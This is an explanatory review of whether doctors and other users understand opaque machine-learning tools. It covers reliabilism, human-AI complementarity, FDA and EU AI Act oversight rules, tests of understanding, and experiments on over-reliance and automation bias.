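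Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan misdescribes what people are missing. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats machine learning models as highly idealised toy models, like Schelling's checkerboard. Jensen rejects the analogy because machine learning models are empirically grounded. They find real dependencies in data, but people don't know which causal mechanisms produce them. She calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and classes the models as phenomenological, meaning that they capture a pattern without explaining it. Similarly, medieval sailors could use tide tables to predict high water centuries before Newton explained how the moon raises it.

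Her diagnosis fits the pneumonia network well. The association between asthma and survival in the records was real, but the doctors needed to know that extra treatment was producing it. The melanoma network's trouble with dark skin is different, because the pattern it learned may not hold outside the original data. Doctors using a single tool can be unsure both why a pattern holds and whether it holds for new patients, and a larger test on new patients would reduce only the second uncertainty.

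### Relying on a good record

A doctor in a busy clinic may only need to know whether to believe an output. Durán and Formanek argue that people can have good reason to believe the results of a computation that nobody can check step by step. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine: an unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next will be good. On Durán and Formanek's view, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is in fact reliable.

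Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability, and Durán later extended the approach to algorithms in general in *Beyond Transparency*. For a program that predicts sepsis, engineers would check that it computes what its designers intended and compare its predictions with what happened to patients. They could build several models with different structures to see whether they agree. They would also look at how well similar programs had done, and ask experienced doctors whether the outputs make sense. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence on its own, but they don't say how to measure how much each source contributes. They also require people to have reasons for trusting the tests themselves, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

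All this can verify the doctor's finding, but it doesn't give her an understanding of it. She may be fully justified in believing that amoxicillin caused the rash and still have no idea what to expect from ampicillin. Computational reliabilism is therefore compatible with Sullivan's view. They conflict only if someone claims that a doctor must understand a result before acting on it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argues that medicine has never met the standard of using only treatments it understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They did so because they had evidence that patients got better. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as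 it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate.

Some medical treatments have harmed patients despite a convincing explanation of why they should work. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but a large trial found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. Insisting on an explanation would not have protected these patients, because their doctors already had one.

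But the comparison supports an AI tool only if the tool has had similar tests. A good drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while high accuracy on stored scans doesn't show that patients do better when their doctors use the tool. An update or a new scanner can also change what an AI tool does, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. And even with aspirin, not knowing the mechanism held researchers back. After John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin blocks the body's production of substances called prostaglandins, they could explain why it both eases pain and irritates the stomach, and they could look for drugs that eased pain without irritating the stomach.

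### New populations and single patients

A tool with a good record can still fail on cases unlike those behind that record. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network trained to replace part of a climate model. It was accurate on its tests but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer than in its training data, a serious fault in a tool for studying a warming world. They attribute AlphaFold's strong record on protein shapes partly to an existing, nearly complete library of the shapes of single protein domains (the compact units that make up proteins). Few new proteins therefore fall far outside AlphaFold's training data.

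An overall accuracy figure can hide such failures. Suppose a mole classifier is right about 940 of 980 patients with light skin and 10 of 20 patients with dark skin. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, but it is wrong about half of the patients with dark skin. A defender of computational reliabilism can answer that the tool is reliable for one group and not for the other, so hospitals should test each group separately. That is good advice, but hospitals can only test groups that somebody has thought of. As Buijsman and Durán note, computational reliabilism doesn't itself specify the range of cases in which a model is reliable. To guess where an untested weakness might lie, a doctor needs some idea of what the tool relies on.

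She also has to apply the result to one person. Suppose a program gives a patient a 12 per cent risk of dying from pneumonia, and she knows that he has severe kidney disease. She should probably raise the estimate if the program didn't take the disease into account, but if it did, raising the estimate would count the disease twice. She therefore needs to know which information the program used and which patients its developers tested it on, but not its weights. Doctors know similar things about aspirin, including its doses, its interactions with other drugs and which patients shouldn't take it, and they learned most of this from observing patients. So London's comparison holds despite the objection, provided that doctors know an AI tool's limits as well as they know a drug's.

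Justifying a decision is harder. London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who wanted expert systems to show that their advice was reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". A patient who asks why she should have surgery usually wants reasons of that kind, and a doctor who can cite only the program's accuracy can't give them. The doctor can still honestly say that the program has been right about most patients like this one, and might justify prescribing lithium in the same way.

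In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a more practical argument against always preferring the most accurate system. Patients benefit from a tool only through what they and their doctors do with its output. If doctors misread an accurate but opaque system, or refuse to use it, a less accurate system that they can interpret may save more lives. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer could vary from one tool to another. The argument shows that comparing the systems' accuracy isn't enough to decide which one a hospital should buy, though it doesn't show that interpretable systems are better.

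### Doctor and tool as a single process

If results depend on how people use a tool, it makes sense to assess the reliability of the two together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, published as a preprint in January, do this by extending computational reliabilism. A patient, on their account, is justified in believing a diagnosis if the doctor and the AI system reached it through a reliable joint process. One piece of evidence for reliability is *complementarity*, which means that the two do better together than either does alone. Let L_H be the doctor's error on a set of cases, L_AI the system's error, and L_HAI their error when they work together. They achieve complementarity on those cases if

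L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

If the doctor gets 12 per cent of cases wrong, the system 10 per cent and the two together 7 per cent, the pair does better than either alone, with a gain of 3 percentage points over the system. Ferrario and colleagues also want institutions to weigh the gain against the resources it takes. If working together takes two extra minutes per case, the hospital gains 1.5 points per extra minute and must decide whether that is worth the doctor's time.

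Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No doctor can improve on a system that never makes a mistake, so a doctor who accepts all its answers would be part of a reliable process without complementarity. If a doctor is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a system 35 per cent and the two working together 30 per cent, they have achieved complementarity but are still unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also look for other evidence, such as tests on the relevant groups of patients and procedures for dealing with software updates. In their model example, a dermatologist reviews the cases where she and the system disagree, and her clinic regularly compares her results, the system's and their joint results. Complementarity seems to be hard to achieve in practice. A meta-analysis they cite of more than a hundred studies found that, on average, people working with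 AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

Even when a doctor and a system diagnose better together than either would alone, the doctor may not understand the diagnosis. If two poor estimates have errors in opposite directions, their average can be better than either, even if the person who averages them knows nothing about the subject. In another example from Ferrario and colleagues, Jack, a mathematics student, does his exercises with an error-prone language model. He makes it show its steps, tries unusual cases and checks the results against his textbook. Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, asks Jack for the answers. Given Jack's record of catching the model's mistakes, Lloyd has some reason to believe the answers. He can hand in correct solutions without being able to do any of the exercises.

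### What the law requires

American and European law both include rules about what the users of medical AI should be able to understand. The American rule, which Congress added in 2016, is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as one. To qualify, the software must enable professionals to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on the recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if professionals can easily review the basis for its recommendations.

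This would treat Sullivan's two medical examples differently. The melanoma network analyses images, so it is a device even though doctors can examine the mole themselves. A program like Deep Patient, which works from written records, might not count as a device, but only if a doctor could review the basis of its predictions. Deep Patient's own developers couldn't explain how it worked.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's purpose and intended patients, the information it needs, the logic or method behind its recommendations, and the data and studies that support it. The software should also show the professional any relevant gaps in a patient's record. So the professional should be able to compare the advice with her own knowledge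 of the patient and of medicine, but she doesn't have to follow the computation. The FDA judges the software and the information that comes with it, but doesn't test whether any doctor has read or understood the basis of a recommendation.

Software that fails to qualify can still be sold, but it is a medical device, and the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. American law thus permits both sides' approaches. A maker can let doctors judge the reasons for themselves, or it can sell an opaque product that is regulated according to how well it works.

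The European Union's AI Act doesn't allow that choice for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under these rules, a doctor has to understand the tool well enough to know when not to follow it, but she doesn't have to explain the disease. She needs a similar understanding to apply a result to a patient with kidney disease.

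Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026 to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, makers of AI medical devices did not yet have to comply with Article 14 in December 2026.

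The Act doesn't prescribe a test of understanding either. A manufacturer has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and a hospital has to choose competent people to do so, but the Act doesn't specify how the hospital should check whether they can recognise a wrong output. An inspector could find the instructions and training records in order without asking any doctor which patients the tool gets wrong.

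## How understanding is measured

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program that reads patients' records and labels their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as high or low. To check whether doctors understand the program, an inspector could ask a doctor how well she understands it, what label it will give the next patient, or why that patient is in danger. The doctor might do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. The table describes eight tests of understanding, using this program as the example.

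| Test | What the doctor does | What it can show she understands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Marks on a scale how well she understands the program or the disease | Whatever the question names, but only in her own opinion | People misjudge their own understanding |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the program's label for a new patient | The tool | Always guessing the commonest label can score well |
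| Counterfactual prediction | Says what change to the record would turn "high" into "low" | The tool | She may know which entry matters but not why |
| Finding planted errors | Reviews labels, some of which the examiner has made wrong | The subject matter and the tool's limits | People who expect errors look harder than they do at work |
| Explaining in her own words | Writes down why the patient is at risk, or why the program says so | Whichever of the two she explains | She can repeat an explanation she has memorised |
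| Oral defence | Answers follow-up questions about her conclusion and how she reached it | The subject matter, the tool and her own procedure | The result depends on the examiner and on how well she speaks under pressure |
| Quiz without the tool | Answers questions about sepsis with the program switched off | The subject matter | Familiar questions test only memory |
| Transfer to a new problem | Handles a kind of case she hasn't practised | The subject matter or the procedure | It is hard to say how new the problem must be |

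### Predicting what the tool will do

Researchers who study AI explanations often use forward simulation because it gives a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed showing people a case with the AI's explanation and asking them to predict the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this is often trivial because many explanations reveal the output. For example, if the explanation is that a fast pulse raised a patient's risk, people can guess "high" without understanding the program.

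Testing people before and after they see explanations helps measure whether their understanding improves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this method to check whether a language model's own explanations help people predict what it will do. But people may also improve just from practice, so a comparison group should go through the same steps without explanations.

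The raw score can mislead too. Suppose the sepsis program labels 15 of 20 new patients as high risk. Someone who knows nothing about it and always answers "high" will be right 15 times, or 75 per cent of the time. A doctor who is right 16 times has done better by one patient, when she could have done better by five. Her chance-corrected skill is

(16 − 15) / (20 − 15) = 0.2,

where 0 means no better than always guessing "high" and 1 means perfect prediction. It is 0.2 however confident she feels.

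Even getting that one extra patient right may be luck. If someone answers "high" for 19 patients and "low" for one picked at random, there is a one in four chance that the program also labelled that patient low, which would bring the score to 16. The inspector could reduce the role of luck by using more patients, preferably with equal numbers of each label.

People can score well without understanding the program by guessing the most common label. A good doctor can also do so by ignoring the program and diagnosing the patients herself. If she is always right and the program is right about 18 of the 20 patients, she will correctly predict 18 of its labels. In Chen and colleagues' terms, she predicts the model's output g from her knowledge of the true answer f, which works wherever the two agree. To find out whether she understands the program, the inspector has to include enough patients whom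 it gets wrong.

Counterfactual tests measure whether people understand how a model's output depends on the case. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, people see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict what the model would do if the case were different. For example, a doctor might have to predict how a program would label the same patient with normal blood pressure.

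Working out which change would turn "high" into "low" is usually harder than predicting the result. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between predicting what result given conditions will produce and intervening, which means finding conditions that would produce a chosen result. People can learn to predict a system by watching enough inputs and outputs, but to intervene they typically need to know which variables to change. Passing a test of either ability shows that a doctor understands the tool, not that she understands the disease. She might correctly say that adding asthma to a record would lower a program's estimate of the risk from pneumonia, while knowing that asthma doesn't protect anyone.

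### Why confidence is a poor measure

Asking people to rate their understanding is much easier than testing it, but in 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people often overrate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

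Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the experiments. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities. One likely reason is that people notice at once when they can't name a capital, but can't easily tell when an explanation of a zipper is complete. People who can name a mechanism's parts may also assume they know how the parts work together.

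Expertise doesn't necessarily keep people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday ones such as WiFi. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil notes that professional scientists may not be so different from laypeople, and Petri Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues for taking that possibility seriously. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access becomes easier.

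Part of the fall in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their rating of one thing after trying to explain something unrelated. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) discusses another possibility, that people take "How does this work?" as a question about use. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker but knows nothing about radio waves might then give herself a high rating that is accurate for the question she thinks she is answering. Both possibilities are good reasons to compare ratings with scored answers instead of relying on a second set of ratings.

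Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, collected both self-ratings and test answers in a study of AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a website where a program used seven facts about each borrower, including credit history and number of dependants, to predict the chance that the borrower would miss a payment. For each prediction, the website shaded a fact red if it had raised the risk and blue if it had lowered it. Forty people took part with a moderator supervising, and 107 did so online on their own. They explored the explanations, described in 50 to 100 words how the program worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw the correct answers. They rated their understanding after each stage.

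The online group had also rated themselves before seeing any explanations, and the explanations raised their average rating from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7. They then answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 2.85 for the supervised group and 1.86 expected from random guessing. The same correction as before, with 1.86 as the baseline, gives a skill score of 0.13 for the online group and 0.16 for the supervised group. After the online participants saw the correct answers, their average rating fell to 3.64, below their rating before the explanations. In the supervised group, 63 per cent lowered their ratings between exploring the explanations and the end of the study, as did 72 per cent of the online group.

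Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group, whose members spent almost 11 minutes on it, compared with less than 7 in the online group. Answering the prediction questions didn't lower the average rating in either group. Most online participants seem to have needed to see the correct answers before they realised how little they could predict.

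The participants were mostly young, educated people with little practical knowledge of AI, and experienced loan officers might have done better. The study shows that explanations made people more confident. It can't show whether they also made people better at predicting the program, because no group answered the prediction questions without having seen explanations.

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) changed a tool to test the link between how predictable people find it and how well they can predict its output. They developed a scale of six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior," which people rate from 1 to 7. They had 200 people work with a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It handled negation badly and classified "Wasn't good..." as positive.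 Participants saw 20 examples, half of which the program had got wrong, predicted its output for new sentences and filled in the scale. For 50 participants, the researchers had added random noise to the word scores.

The noise clearly lowered the accuracy of people's predictions, but it had no detectable effect on how predictable they found the program (p = 0.67). The lower accuracy doesn't mean that they understood the program's rule less well, because random noise is unpredictable and even the program's designer would have made more mistakes. The participants failed to notice that the program had become harder to predict, although with only 25 people at each of two noise levels, the experiment could have missed a small drop in the ratings.

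Across all 200 people, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.05. But in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for other measures, including trust, higher ratings went with moderately better predictions, while higher trust went with worse ones. How the program presented its reasons also affected the ratings. People who saw the important words highlighted in colour gave higher ratings than people who saw the same information as bar charts, but they predicted no better.

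An earlier experiment by Schuff and colleagues used an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, and people's ratings did vary with how predictable that system was. The researchers suspect that participants judging restaurant reviews relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive, which nobody could do with the shapes. If so, practitioners may be especially prone to this mistake, because they use AI tools on subjects they already know.

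People can also underestimate how much they understand. Schuff and colleagues cite a study in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of failure. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer tested a way to make such judgments more accurate. Some of their 244 physics students only watched an explanatory video, while others also had to apply its content to a new situation. Those who applied it overestimated their understanding by 0.69 standard deviations less than those who only watched.

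Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also point to evidence that people can feel they have understood an explanation that teaches a common misconception. In one sense they have, since they may be able to repeat it perfectly. So an examiner has to check whether the explanation is true, as well as whether the person has followed it.

### Grading people by what they can do

If feelings of understanding are unreliable, researchers can define understanding by what people can do. Speith and colleagues propose six groups of abilities for understanding an AI system, and illustrate them with a program that ranks job applicants. A hiring manager who *recognises* the output knows that it puts an applicant called April in tenth place. Someone who can *assess* it can tell when the ranking is unreasonable. The next ability is *predicting* how the program will rank somebody. *Intervening* could mean changing an application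 to improve its rank, and *explaining* means saying how the ranking comes about. The most demanding ability is *designing* such a system, which includes specifying how its parts work together. Training a large neural network isn't enough for this, because its builders don't specify how it works inside.

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. An engineer might explain exactly how the program reached its ranking without knowing enough about the job to see that the ranking is absurd. People also need different abilities for different purposes. April needs to assess whether her rejection was fair, while an auditor also has to predict whether the program will go on treating groups of applicants fairly. A developer who finds that it treats them unfairly must be able to intervene. Speith and colleagues criticise the demand for "sufficient understanding" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act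 because it ignores these differences. Under their scheme, an inspector could ask a hospital which abilities its doctors need and choose the tests to match.

This scheme is about understanding the tool. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron, Henk de Regt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar one for understanding the subject matter, using three kinds of question. A what-question asks for information, such as which drug gave a patient a rash. A why-question asks for an explanation, and a contrast can make it more demanding, such as why this patient got a rash when another patient on the same drug didn't. A what-if question asks what would have happened under other conditions, such as if the patient had taken a related drug.

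Barman and colleagues regard understanding as a matter of degree, so each person or machine would get a score, and some questions would count more than others. They keep the easier questions because people who can't yet answer any what-if questions may still understand something, and a test of only what-if questions would give them all zero. What-if questions also vary in difficulty. For a weight bouncing on a spring, a student might have to say what a stiffer spring would do, or what would happen if the spring broke.

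Barman and colleagues also revise Krenn and colleagues' test with a teacher, a student and a referee, because a teacher and student who share a false theory could pass it. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions on the same material, and measure the improvement. A hospital could use the same method to find out whether doctors learn anything about sepsis from working with the program, provided it switched the program off for both tests.

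So far this is a design for a benchmark. Specialists in each field would have to write the questions, and Barman and colleagues admit it is hard to decide what score is enough. In November 2025 the podcast Brain Inspired reported that de Regt and his collaborators had begun studying whether such a benchmark is possible.

### Whether passing is enough

Someone could pass any fixed test by memorising the answers or, more simply, by handing in an AI tool's explanation as their own. Shen and Tamkin prevented such copying by quizzing programmers without the AI assistant they had just practised with, but removing the tool doesn't stop people from memorising. Speith and colleagues argue that parroting an explanation doesn't count as explaining, and that examiners can expose it by asking people to rephrase the explanation or make predictions about a range of altered cases. Barman and colleagues recommend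 asking about unusual contrasts and keeping the questions off the internet.

An advantage of an oral defence is that the examiner can base each question on the last answer. A programmer may say from memory that her code sends the same key with every retry so that no customer pays twice. The examiner can then ask what happens if the server takes the payment but its reply gets lost, or if the server deletes old keys after an hour. Nobody can prepare a separate answer to every such question, so a person who keeps answering correctly probably understands the code, though this isn't proof. Speith and colleagues accept that, on more demanding philosophical accounts, even a reliable test of abilities is only a fallible sign of understanding.

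People can also fail a test of something they understand, because they are nervous, express themselves badly, or have a skill they can't put into words. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) distinguishes *enabledness*, knowing how to do or decide something, from *comprehension*, knowing that something is so. An oral examination could badly underrate an endoscopist whose understanding of polyps is mostly enabledness. A fairer test would be to give her new recordings with the detector switched off and count the polyps she finds.

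A doctor may be able to find polyps without being able to explain how, but she needs to put her reasons into words to tell a colleague why an AI detector is wrong about one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) sets a stricter standard for science, which skill without explanation would not meet. Scientists should be able to explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations of their work, and to challenge a claim and reject it when necessary.

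But the same paper adds that scientific understanding doesn't belong to any one individual. In a hospital, a radiologist may understand the disease, an engineer the detector and a statistician how they tested it, although none could answer all of an inspector's questions alone. The inspector would get a fairer picture by questioning them together. She should also question them separately, to find out what nobody could explain if one of them left.

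## Experiments on explanations and wrong advice

If an AI program wrongly labels a patient as high-risk for sepsis, a doctor who understands either sepsis or the program may notice the mistake. Developers often add an explanation of the program's output to make this more likely. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, with or without an explanation, and count how often they follow the advice.

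Their main measure is the *over-reliance rate*, the share of wrong advice that a person accepts. Suppose the sepsis program labels 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Dr Adams accepts every label, so she is also right about 80 patients. Dr Brown overrules 8 of the 80 correct labels and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Since there are only two labels, overruling a wrong one gives the right answer, so he is right about 80 − 8 + 8 = 80 patients too. But her over-reliance rate is 20/20, or 100 per cent, and his is 12/20, or 60 per cent.

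If the program were right about only 60 of 100 patients, the same habits would make Adams right about 60 and Brown right about 70. If it were right about 95, Adams would be right about 95 and Brown about 88. So a low over-reliance rate doesn't always help patients. It doesn't always come from understanding either, since somebody who distrusts computers and rejects all their advice has a rate of zero. Researchers also need to count how much correct advice people reject, which is none for Adams and 10 per cent for Brown.

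### Seeing how a model works

One way to explain a model is to make it simple enough to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this approach with 3,800 people, most of whom used a model to help estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The model was a formula that added up an amount for each feature of an apartment, including $350,000 for every bathroom. The formula used either two features or eight, and some participants saw it while others saw only its result. Everyone judged the same apartments and almost always saw the same predictions, so differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

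In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better on average by accepting every prediction unchanged.

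The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot this, but their own estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction than those of people who saw only the tool's output. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. Seeing a simple formula helped people predict the tool's results, which is a standard test of understanding it, but seeing a formula also made them worse at noticing a large error.

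Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In another experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. This resembles Ginac's proposed check for telling a lapse from a lack of understanding. Most of these people apparently knew enough to correct the price once the note drew their attention to the apartment. However, they were laypeople paid a flat fee, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without a note.

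Professionals can also struggle with explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had a widely used tool that charts how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, contributes to the prediction. The researchers had prepared six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. In one, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as someone might do to fill in missing ages.

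This made the predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants remarked on it, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Ten realised that a model built on 1994 data might not work today, but only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

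Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and gave about half of them nonsensical charts, which presented the least important facts as the most important and vice versa. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the charts. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Both groups rated the model as about equally ready for use, and roughly two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably. Some trusted the charts because the software was popular. People also have to understand the explanation itself, and few participants in this research could accurately describe what the charts showed.

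### Informing people or just persuading them

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, including an explanation that persuaded them without giving them any understanding. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

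Bansal's group therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their 1,626 online participants. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions. Some people saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted parts of the review or gave a short argument for an answer. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90 per cent right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

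On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also explained its choice. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as would be expected if the explanations simply persuaded people to accept the answer. The two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, people caught more of the AI's errors when it explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those recommendations were wrong, and so learned to trust the AI less.

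They also tried explanations that showed the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations, but their final answers were not significantly better. Someone who suspects the AI is wrong about a logic question still has to solve it, and an explanation that gives good reasons for doubt may not help with that.

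Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations had so often failed. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they expect to gain from it. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking perfectly gains a person 10 cents per question on average. Anyone who thinks the effort isn't worth 10 cents will accept the advice. An explanation can change this decision only if it makes checking easier. In the law school task, reading and judging an argument for an answer may take about as much work as answering the question.

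Five studies tested the idea with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort, explanations reduced over-reliance. Easier explanations and higher payments for correct answers reduced it further. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

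The maze studies show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations because anyone can check, without understanding the AI, whether a route leads to the exit. A detector's box around a possible polyp is also easy to check, but a predicted risk of 12 per cent is not, even with a list of the facts that raised it.

Whether an explanation helps can also depend on its form. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people a language model's reasons either as text or as a graph with lines linking each premise to the conclusions it supports or opposes. Both versions had the same content. After answering each of 15 questions, participants saw the model's reasons and could change their answer. For five questions, the model's reasons supported a wrong answer.

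On verbal logic puzzles, people with graphs followed the model's wrong reasoning less often than people with text, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 points on hard questions. But on puzzles about patterns in pictures, people with graphs corrected the model's errors less often, by 23 points. Wang and colleagues think a graph suits a logic puzzle because each box can hold one step of the argument, whereas with a picture puzzle, people have to keep translating between the graph and the picture. In both cases, people were more satisfied with the format they did worse with.

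### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for every mammogram and presented it as coming from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

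Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience clearly helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

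The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines what they gained from correct suggestions with what they lost from wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the two. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert, so some of the apparent tendency to trust AI too much may be a tendency to trust advice too much, whatever its source.

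A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers typically found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but 39 per cent when they had the AI. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. But the same readers also worked without the AI, so the study gives better evidence of harm than the mammography experiment does.

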